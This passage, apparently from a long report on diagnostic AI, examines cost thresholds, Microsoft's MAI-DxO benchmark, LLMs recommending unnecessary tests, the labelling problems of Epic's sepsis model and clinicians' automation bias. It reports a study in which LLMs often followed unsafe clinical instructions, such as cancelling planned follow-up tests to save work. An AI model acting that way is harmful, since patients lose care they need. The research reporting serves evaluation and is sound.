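| Healthy patients tested | 950 | 0 |
| Patients with the disease who go untested | 0 | 50 |
| Total cost if a missed case counts as 99 | 950 | 4,950 |
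| Total cost if a missed case counts as 9 | 950 | 450 |

Testing nobody is correct by the insurer's accounts and saves more than half the cost, but by the fuller accounts it is about five times as bad as testing everyone. The model gives every patient the same 5% risk under both, so its AUROC and calibration are identical. If the screen shows only "test not recommended", the doctor cannot tell whether the patient's risk is low or the insurer's threshold is high.

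A diagnostic system's target can include money, but the insurer's target is wrong because it counts the insurer's own losses in full and leaves out most of the patient's. If scanning a healthy patient delays someone else's diagnosis, the harm from that delay belongs in C_FP, the cost of a false positive, and leaving it out would set the threshold too low. In principle, every pound can be converted into the health it would have bought for other patients, so that health is compared with health, but in practice people disagree about the conversion.

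The formula also simplifies clinical practice by assuming that the predicted risk is right, that the test finds every case, and that each mistake is equally bad for every patient. If the test finds only 80% of cases, the 1% threshold rises to about 1.25%, because testing prevents less harm. And a frail 90-year-old may lose more from an invasive test, and gain less from a diagnosis, than a 40-year-old.

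Anyone who knows a threshold *t* can calculate the ratio behind it, (1 − t) / t. The clinicians who put the reasonable range for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, at 5% to 40% were therefore treating one missed cancer as being as bad as 1.5 to 19 needless advanced operations. They had no obvious financial stake in the answer. A hospital that buys a system should at least ask for the ratio and find out who chose it.

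This is harder with an LLM, which gives advice in words and usually has no threshold to look up. A recent symposium on responsible AI in health care proposed "Values In the Model" labels to disclose the clinical values built into a system's recommendations. Basu (2026) points out that nobody had the data to fill in such a label, and began testing how four families of LLMs respond when patients state what matters to them.

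### Microsoft's benchmark of accuracy and cost

Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to measure cost and accuracy together in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. An LLM with the full case file supplies the answers, inventing plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. Another LLM scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

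A case costs $300 for each visit plus the price of every test. The prices come from a list that a large American health system published in 2023.

Microsoft's own entry is MAI-DxO, software that has a single LLM play five doctors who debate what to do next. One doctor argues for cheaper tests and against expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much. The software can run on many models, and the results here are for OpenAI's o3.

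| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians' row is not a fair comparison because the physicians were all generalists, worked on only the 56 most recent cases and could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Comparing o3 alone with MAI-DxO is more useful because it shows that much of o3's testing added nothing. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain MRI among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO included a question about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

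Nori and colleagues sensibly report accuracy and cost separately, so readers can apply their own weights. Removing the budget from MAI-DxO adds $2,339 per case and solves about six more of the 304 cases, which is roughly $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether this is worth paying depends on what the six patients had, but the benchmark counts every wrong diagnosis equally, whether the disease was mild or fatal.

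The cost figure is also a proxy, which the researchers hoped would reflect other drawbacks of testing, such as invasiveness and delay. They acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider risk, discomfort, waiting times and whether the test is available locally. The figure leaves these out, along with the patient's travel and the doctor's time writing reports.

A test's price is a poor guide to some of its risks, since an MRI scan can cost more than a riskier procedure. In a case from June 2025, MAI-DxO ordered a needle biopsy of tissue beside a 63-year-old woman's kidney or aorta. The biopsy was probably justified, but the score would be the same whether she bled or went home that evening.

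Waiting time is a clearer example, because the researchers ran the comparison. MAI-DxO normally orders up to three tests at once. When they limited it to one at a time on the 56 most recent cases, accuracy stayed at 83.9% and the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. They kept the more expensive batched ordering for their main results because doctors had told them it spares patients discomfort and waiting. A developer who tuned the system on accuracy and cost alone would have chosen the cheaper version, and patients would have waited longer for a diagnosis.

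None of the 304 patients was healthy, so the benchmark cannot measure false positives. This matters because much of the harm from needless testing is to healthy people.

### The case for counting cost

Supporters of counting cost argue that a system rewarded only for finding disease will order too many tests, which harms patients. Dean Ariel, a family doctor and AI researcher at the Israeli health organisation Clalit, gave an example in an interview for ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*. A patient who has had stomach pain for two weeks asks for a colonoscopy without a medical reason to have one. The examination requires sedation and can injure the bowel. Even a harmless scan can lead to worry, more tests and unnecessary treatment. An MRI of the back, for example, often shows a bulging disc, which many people have without any pain.

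Doctors call care "low-value" when it brings little or no net benefit to health. When a procedure is both useless and risky, avoiding it saves money and protects patients. *Reducing unwarranted variation in low-value health care in Norway* describes a programme that chose its first targets partly on that basis. The programme looked for procedures that were expensive, common in some regions but not others, and at least moderately risky. One of its targets was endoscopy of the stomach in patients under 45.

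Better knowledge may achieve some of this without a reward for saving money. HealthDay's *greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 American internists and nearly 900,000 of their Medicare patients. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on a test of clinical knowledge were less likely to receive any of 25 low-value services. The doctors may have differed in other ways, though. The Norwegian team also notes that advice campaigns have had little effect on how often doctors carry out such procedures.

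LLMs learn from the same medical literature, and Ariel wanted to know whether they had also learned when not to intervene. With Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University and a colleague at Rabin Medical Center, he tested six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They based their scenarios on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against unnecessary care. For each recommendation, they wrote ten scenarios in which the right answer was to avoid the intervention and five in which the patient needed it, according to UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses*. A young man whose back hurts after moving furniture does not need a scan, for instance, but a woman who has had breast cancer and has new back pain at night does.

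Each model answered every scenario three times, for a total of 4,050 answers. The models recommended an intervention in 5.4% of the answers where none was needed, and advised against care in 0.6% of the answers where it was necessary.

Most of the unnecessary interventions came from two topics. The models recommended an electrocardiogram for low-risk patients in 28.3% of answers and an ultrasound for small thyroid nodules in 42.8%. With 180 answers per topic, that is about 128 of the roughly 146 errors. On the other 13 topics, the error rate was below 1%.

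Doctors also disagree on both topics. The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology give different advice about nodules smaller than a centimetre, so a model can follow a respectable guideline and still get the answer wrong. In *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, Laban told The Jewish Chronicle that, on the same disputed cases, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time. A patient who consults only one chatbot will not see that disagreement.

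The models withheld needed care in only about eight answers, but this error may matter as much as the more common one of giving unnecessary care. With equal numbers of each kind of case, withholding needed care 0.6% of the time does as much total harm as giving unnecessary care 5.4% of the time if withholding is nine times as bad. For the woman with a history of breast cancer, it is surely more than nine times as bad.

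The scenarios were deliberately clear, in English, and separate from any longer conversation. The Russian article *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* reports that an AI system graded the answers first, and doctors then checked them and settled the disputed ones. The team has not yet tested whether a model keeps to its advice when an anxious patient insists on a scan.

Still, the results weaken the argument that a system needs a reward for saving money before it will avoid unnecessary tests, because the scenarios never mentioned a budget. o3's heavy testing in Microsoft's benchmark supports that argument, but those cases were exceptionally difficult, and the model was instructed to make sure it ordered enough tests to reach a diagnosis. Together, the findings suggest that current models have learned most of the standard advice against unnecessary tests, but that the task they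 are given can lead them to depart from it.

### Instructions to save work

A hospital can also push a model towards too little care. Even if the developer's training had nothing to do with cost, a manager who writes the model's instructions can make saving work a goal with one sentence.

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested how LLMs respond to that kind of request. The researchers gave 20 models 601 cases in which someone asks for something unsafe. They wrote 501 of the cases from 50 templates, with requests such as ignoring an allergy warning or falsifying a record, and based the other 100 on real discharge notes. In one of those 100, the notes call for blood tests and a follow-up visit within a week, but someone asks the model not to arrange either, "to reduce workload". The model then chooses between two harmful actions and two safe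 ones.

The team repeated every case with different kinds of pressure, such as an order from a superior or a claim that someone else would take responsibility. They also ran each version with and without a short reminder to check or escalate anything that conflicts with patient safety. Ten runs of every combination produced just over ten million answers.

| | Harmful choices without the reminder | Harmful choices with it |
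|---|---|---|
| All cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Cases written by the researchers | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Cases from discharge notes | 46.6% | 24.5% |

The overall figures cover every kind of unsafe request, so they do not measure how often a model will skip monitoring to save work. The discharge cases are a closer measure, although they also include other requests, such as stopping antibiotics early. Without the reminder, the models made a harmful choice in almost half of the discharge cases.

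Pressure made only a small difference, although the paper's title emphasises obedience to authority. In the discharge cases without the reminder, the models chose a harmful action 44.4% of the time with no added pressure and 48.6% of the time when a superior gave the order. Omar and colleagues suggest that unsafe requests in ordinary clinical wording look legitimate, which would explain why the models did so much worse on the discharge notes than on the invented cases.

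The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models, according to Market Business News's report on the version published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. It costs almost nothing, so a hospital has little reason to leave it out. But a quarter of the answers to the discharge cases were still harmful. In about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs, the answers did not all fall into the same category, so a hospital learns little from trying an instruction once and getting a safe answer.

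These percentages are not estimates of risk in a real hospital. The models had to choose from four options, and the researchers did not give the same cases to human clinicians, some of whom would presumably also have cancelled the blood tests. The Mount Sinai evaluation also counts following the original plan as safe, so a model could score perfectly by never cancelling anything, although the *Annals* study shows that some planned tests are unnecessary. A hospital should run both kinds of evaluation on its system, since an instruction that improves one result may worsen the other.

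### A limit on spending

A hospital that cannot afford every useful test can state that limit openly instead of changing the risk estimates or the threshold. In an invented example, a clinic has a scanner that finds every case of a disease, and its 1,000 patients fall into three groups.

| Risk of disease | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 3 |

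If the clinic can pay for 100 scans, it should scan the patients at 20% risk. That would find 20 cases and miss 18. Another 300 scans would find 15 more, or one for every 20 scans. A manager can show those figures to whoever controls the budget.

A limit and a weight are closely related mathematically. A clinic that stops after the first 100 patients makes the same choices as one that uses a threshold between 5% and 20%, and so treats a missed case as being as bad as between 4 and 19 false alarms. A tight limit can therefore harm as many patients as a bad threshold.

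When the budget limit is separate from the threshold, the doctor's screen can show that a patient at 5% risk ought to have a scan and that none is available. The doctor can then look for a scan elsewhere, watch the patient more closely or complain. If the developers had raised the threshold to fit the budget, the screen would show the same patient as not needing a scan.

If twice as many patients arrive in winter, a fixed threshold doubles the spending, while a fixed limit leaves half of the patients at 20% risk without a scan. The software will keep to the limit, so someone at the hospital has to notice the shortfall and decide what to do.

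MAI-DxO is a small example of a cost limit in use. In the budgeted version, the software keeps a running total of the price of the tests it has ordered and can cancel some of them. Nori and colleagues found that accuracy fell further as they reduced the budget. They counted only the correct diagnoses lost and did not examine which patients were affected.

Medicare is trying a different sort of limit in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain procedures, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis, and a human clinician has to confirm any refusal. The patient's doctor has already made the diagnosis and recommended the procedure, and the review determines whether Medicare will pay for it. But the companies receive a share of the money that their refusals save, so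 their income rises with each refusal whether or not the patient needed the procedure. Medicare can offset this by checking the quality of the decisions and adjusting the payments, so the pilot's safety depends heavily on how well these checks detect wrongful refusals.

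## Whether the labels in patient records stand for the disease

A hospital record lists what staff noticed and did. A doctor who suspects an infection orders a blood culture, prescribes antibiotics and writes down a diagnosis, which a clerk later turns into a billing code. Developers have to build the label "this patient had the disease" from entries like these. The entries depend on the patient's care as well as the illness, much as spending did in the care management algorithm.

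Sepsis is hard to label because no single test confirms it. Under Sepsis-3, a common research definition, a patient has sepsis if her organs deteriorate around the time of a suspected infection. Software cannot read a doctor's suspicion directly, so researchers infer it from a culture of blood or another body fluid together with at least two doses of antibiotics. If nobody suspects sepsis, the patient gets neither, and the data show her as never having had it.

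The same actions can also be inputs to the system, which may then learn that patients who have blood cultures often turn out to have sepsis. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* distinguishes two biases. Incorporation bias occurs when an input also helps define the outcome, as antibiotics do for sepsis. Diagnostic suspicion bias arises because some tests appear in the record only if a clinician already suspected the diagnosis.

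Doctors' actions carry a lot of information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models were given only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, they came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record.

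### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of American hospitals use Epic Systems' electronic record software. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 and recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The positive predictive value follows from these counts:

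cases with an alert = 2,552 − 1,709 = 843

positive predictive value = 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%

alerted patients per true case = 6,971 / 843 ≈ 8

About 6.6% of all the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so an alert did not quite double the probability of sepsis. The absence of an alert gave little reassurance either, since 5.4% of patients without one had it.

Doctors were already treating many of the 843 patients. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. A supporter of the model could fairly say that 183 delayed treatments in under a year is serious, and that alerts might have shortened some of the delays. The study looked back at old records, so it cannot show whether they would have.

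### The dispute over billing codes

Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, blamed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures on the label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said that Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, although billing habits differ between hospitals and between departments. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. By his account, the developers had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A warning would help most in the cases that clinicians miss.

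Singh said that his team and Epic defined sepsis and its timing differently, and that his team's definition was closer to the ones Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) use. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

The Michigan label also depended on what clinicians did, though less heavily. Patients could qualify by meeting the CDC's criteria, which require cultures and antibiotics as well as organ failure. They could also qualify with a diagnostic code, if it was accompanied by signs of inflammation and a failing organ within six hours of each other.

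In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 patient visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis to measure how much the choice of definition matters.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
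|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

One definition of sepsis gives about two and a half times as many cases as another in the same patients. A model trained on Sepsis-3 labels had a higher AUROC when tested against SEP-1 labels, so a high AUROC does not show that a definition is the right one.

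Billing codes can also distort evidence about patient outcomes. When a second Michigan study criticised the model in 2024, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of its positive effect on patients. Dutta and colleagues describe one study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. That study identified sepsis by billing codes, and alerts may lead staff to notice and bill for milder cases. Suppose a hospital bills 100 patients for sepsis and 20 die. After introducing alerts, it also bills 50 milder cases, of whom two die. The death rate falls from 20% to about 15% even if the alerts saved nobody.

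### Predictions made after doctors have acted

The timing of a prediction matters, as a hypothetical case shows. At 9 a.m. a patient's score is 3. At 10 a.m. a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The software registers the orders, and at 10.20 a.m. her score reaches 9 and triggers an alert. At noon her kidney results worsen and she meets the formal definition of sepsis.

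A researcher who counts every prediction made before noon will credit the model with 100 minutes of warning, even though the doctor had acted 20 minutes before the alert. If the researcher counts every prediction until the patient goes home, the model gets credit even for an alert that evening, when the patient is already in intensive care.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well the original Epic model performs when these late predictions are left out. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Their signs that clinicians had begun to act were the first orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the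 patient met the definition of sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the definition and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of alerted patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert at that stage gave the doctor almost no information. The model's inputs included antibiotics, and Kamran and colleagues concluded that most of its apparent accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness.

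Some of the fall has other causes. Less information is available early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the definition. To allow for this, the team built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar data. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. On this rough comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop at the last step would have happened even if it had not used orders.

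The length of each patient's observation probably matters too. Kamran and colleagues gave each hospitalisation its highest score within the period they were examining. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a study of intensive care in Berlin, points out that longer stays give a score more chances to reach a high value by luck. Patients with sepsis at Michigan stayed a median of 268 hours and the others 86, which favours the model when every prediction counts. But the patients with sepsis met the definition after a median of only five hours. Counting their scores only up to that point, while counting the other patients' scores for days, biases the comparison against the model. Kamran and colleagues do not describe matching the two groups for time, so 0.87 probably overstates the model's performance and 0.47 may somewhat understate it.

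Even the onset time in the middle row of the table may be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model that alerts four hours before the label would seem early in a validation study, but its alert would come three hours after the clinicians' average choice. Clinicians reading a case for a survey are probably more alert than those on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller.

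### Epic's newer model in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and each hospital system adjusts it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems after those systems switched to the new version of the model. The researchers set the threshold separately at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis.

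| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met Sepsis-3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case that began within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
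| Median warning before clinicians acted, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The newer model is better. On the same patients, the original had an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The newer model also keeps most of its accuracy when scored only on predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

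The figures vary a lot between sites. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model works better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on those that very sick patients develop in hospital. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports a similar pattern for the original version, which did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

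The mix of patients also helps to explain why these AUROCs are so much higher than the 0.63 from 2021. That figure came from patients admitted to hospital, while the newer studies include emergency visits. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Including them raises the AUROC because it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a high fever. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

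The exclusion in the last row of the table makes the model's sensitivity look higher than it is. Epic advises disregarding scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30.1% of the cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases. Doctors had probably already spotted some of the excluded patients, but the hospital should not expect the software to help with them.

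Most alerts are still false. At the four sites, 74% to 87% of patients who triggered an alert did not develop sepsis under the definition, and staff who see so many false alerts may stop paying attention. Dutta and colleagues found the same problem with their model, which flagged 21% of all visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases at a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity, but had a positive predictive value of 11%. No threshold they tried raised that value above 50%.

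The two studies got different results when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. The AUROC hardly changed at the four sites but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 in Massachusetts, although Dutta and colleagues write that accuracy did not significantly worsen before clinicians recognised sepsis. Leaving out later predictions can also change which patients remain in the comparison, so part of this fall may be unrelated to doctors' suspicions. But a lactate test was the first sign of action in nearly half of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues examined, so hospitals have good reason to check the AUROC before the first lactate order themselves.

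Neither study measured whether the newer model saves lives.

### Treatment that hides risk

A system can learn misleading patterns from accurate labels, because treatment changes patients' outcomes. The best-known example is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which describes a 1990s project that used pneumonia patients' records to predict who would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home.

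One of the methods produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew this was wrong as a guide to treatment. Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose that 100 pneumonia patients who also have asthma go to intensive care and five die, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die. A model trained on these deaths correctly predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma. The hospital considers this low and sends the next 100 home, where 20 die. The model estimated how often these patients die with the usual intensive care, but the hospital needed to know how often they would die without it.

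More data would not have helped, because it would have shown the same pattern. The rule would have improved accuracy in a test on past patients, since those with asthma did survive more often. The most accurate model was a neural network with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. The researchers chose the simpler model for use with patients because nobody could see what the network had learned, and it might well have learned the asthma rule too.

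Caruana and colleagues proposed models that show each factor's contribution separately, so that doctors can find such an effect and remove it. This works when the effect looks absurd to a doctor, as the asthma effect did. But a distortion in an obscure blood result could look plausible, and doctors would then leave it in.

Sepsis labels can have the same problem. If early antibiotics prevent a patient's organs from failing, she never meets the definition of sepsis, and her record is labeled as negative. A model trained on such records could learn that the signs that prompted her doctor to act quickly are harmless.

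### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

The asthma rule came from past treatment. Once a hospital uses a model, the model also influences future treatment. Challen and colleagues listed self-fulfilling predictions as a medium-term hazard. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses them mathematically and shows that a model can harm patients even when its AUROC after deployment stays the same or improves.

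In a hypothetical case, a hospital gives radiotherapy to 200 cancer patients, half with fast-growing tumours and half with slow-growing ones. A model learns from their records that fast-growing tumours carry a higher risk of death within a year. The hospital could then withhold radiotherapy from patients with such tumours as futile, or treat them more intensively.

| | Deaths, fast-growing | Deaths, slow-growing | AUROC of the model |
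|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.65 |
| Radiotherapy withheld from the high-risk group | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.81 |
| More intensive treatment for the high-risk group | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |

Withholding treatment from patients the model calls high-risk causes 30 more deaths, but it makes the model look much better by AUROC because those patients now die more often. The better use of the model prevents 30 deaths but makes it look worthless by the same measure. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would therefore keep withholding treatment and abandon the better use.

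Checking calibration gives a partial warning. If the model predicts a 60% risk of death for patients with fast-growing tumours and 90% of them die, a safety team would notice. But calibration would also be off after the helpful change, when only 30% died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that perfect calibration after deployment suggests the model has not changed anyone's outcome. If the hospital responds to the poor calibration by retraining the model on the new deaths, the model will predict a 90% risk, and withholding radiotherapy will seem even more justified.

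This result is theoretical and does not measure how often hospitals make the mistake. It holds only if doctors act on the prediction and the treatment they withhold would have worked.

A sepsis alert can also lead to the diagnosis that counts it as correct. The alert may persuade a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. If the patient's organs are also deteriorating for some other reason, those orders are enough to make her a Sepsis-3 case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but the older model's alerts could have affected the earlier records in the same way. The Massachusetts study avoids the problem because its software stored the scores without showing them to clinicians.

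### Testing a model before anyone suspects the disease

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues want hospitals to ask, before deploying a model, whether the information its accuracy depends on will exist when staff most need help, and whether anyone has tested the model under those conditions.

The developer first states when clinicians will use the system. Ranking patients who are already under investigation is a legitimate use, and a model that does this may rely on doctors' orders. If the developer claims that the system warns staff before they suspect anything, that claim needs different evidence.

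The next step is to trace where each input comes from. Every patient has a routine temperature reading, but an unplanned lactate test was usually ordered because somebody was worried. Deleting the orders from the data does not remove every sign of that worry, since a worried nurse also checks blood pressure more often. Ordinary checks for leaked data will miss this problem because they look for information recorded after the prediction, and the lactate order was already in the record.

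Researchers then evaluate the model only on predictions made before a visible sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as the first note that mentions it or the first relevant test. They choose the sign in advance and repeat the analysis with other reasonable signs. The 2024 Michigan study and both 2026 studies used versions of this method.

If a developer claims that a system recognises deterioration before staff do, Yang and colleagues also require reviewers, or carefully validated rules, to establish when the change first became recognisable. In their example, reviewers assess patients on the third day after pancreatic surgery using only what was in the record by 6 a.m., without knowing who later had complications. Other researchers can then compare the model's alerts with the reviewers' judgements.

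Suppose the reviewers see no problem in the 6 a.m. record but recognise one in the noon record, and the surgeon orders a scan at 4 p.m.

| Time of the model's alert | How to interpret it |
|---|---|
| 5 a.m. | A prediction, because the problem was not yet recognisable |
| 10 a.m. | Unclear, because the problem became recognisable at some point between 6 a.m. and noon |
| 2 p.m. | Recognition two hours before the surgeon acted |
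| 5 p.m. | Too late to show early recognition |

This method has an advantage over Sepsis-3 labels because reviewers can identify a deterioration that nobody treated. The model has to run without displaying alerts during the test, because an alert could prompt the surgeon to order the scan sooner.

The proposal comes from a viewpoint article without data, so nobody yet knows how well it works or what it costs. Having qualified clinicians review the same patient at several points in time is expensive. Yang and colleagues suggest reviewing only a sample of patients and having other reviewers reassess part of it, but agreement between reviewers does not prove that they are right. Like the doctors in Nigeria who judged care from notes, the reviewers also depend on the record and cannot see signs that nobody wrote down.

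The time of the first order also only approximates when a doctor began to suspect the disease. A surgeon may have been worried since the morning but decided to wait, in which case she learned nothing new from the 2 p.m. alert. In other hospitals, a lactate test may be routine and not reflect any suspicion. Yang and colleagues also warn that leaving out later predictions changes which patients are compared, so a fall in accuracy does not measure how much the model was relying on doctors' judgement.

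The framework does not solve the asthma problem either. Yang and colleagues treat it as a separate causal question, which researchers can answer only by comparing how similar patients fare under different treatments.

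## Whether clinicians catch the system's errors

Faulty labels, badly chosen thresholds and patients unlike those in the training data can all lead a diagnostic system to give wrong advice. The usual safeguard is the clinician who reads that advice. The argument for supervised deployment and the safety case for Paige Prostate Suite both rely on the clinician's judgement.

A clinician who supervises a diagnostic system well accepts its correct advice, rejects its wrong advice, and notices what it left out. In *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022) describe a spectrum from rejecting a system entirely to accepting it blindly, and point out that patients can suffer at both ends. A doctor who ignores every alert avoids the system's mistakes but gets no help from it.

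Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, as when a radiologist calls a harmless shadow a tumour because the software circled it. In an omission error, she fails to act because the system did not prompt her, as when she misses a tumour that the software did not mark. Omission errors are probably harder to prevent, since the screen shows nothing for her to disagree with.

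### How average accuracy can hide new errors

In a hypothetical example, a doctor reads 1,000 scans and gets 800 right without help. A system gets 900 right and 100 wrong. When she uses the system, she tends to agree with it.

| | Correct without the system | Correct with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 900 scans the system gets right | 720 (80%) | 828 (92%) |
| 100 scans the system gets wrong | 80 (80%) | 40 (40%) |
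| All 1,000 scans | 800 (80%) | 868 (86.8%) |

Her total errors fall from 200 to 132, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would show an improvement. But on the scans the system gets wrong, her errors triple from 20 to 60. If most of the errors she avoids are false alarms and most of the new ones are missed cancers, patients could be worse off on balance.

Her overall accuracy also depends on how often the system is wrong. She gains 12 percentage points on the scans it gets right and loses 40 points on the others. If *e* is the share of scans it gets wrong, she does better with the system only when:

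(1 − e) × 12 > e × 40, or e < 12 / 52 ≈ 23%

A system can cross that threshold when a hospital changes its equipment. The retinal imaging model mentioned earlier had an error rate of 46.6% on images from another vendor's equipment. At that rate, this doctor's accuracy would fall to about 68%, below the 80% she achieves alone, unless she realised that the system had become unreliable and stopped following it.

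### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias in medicine is older than modern AI. Many electrocardiograph machines print a suggested diagnosis beside the heart tracing. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of tracings that the computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots.

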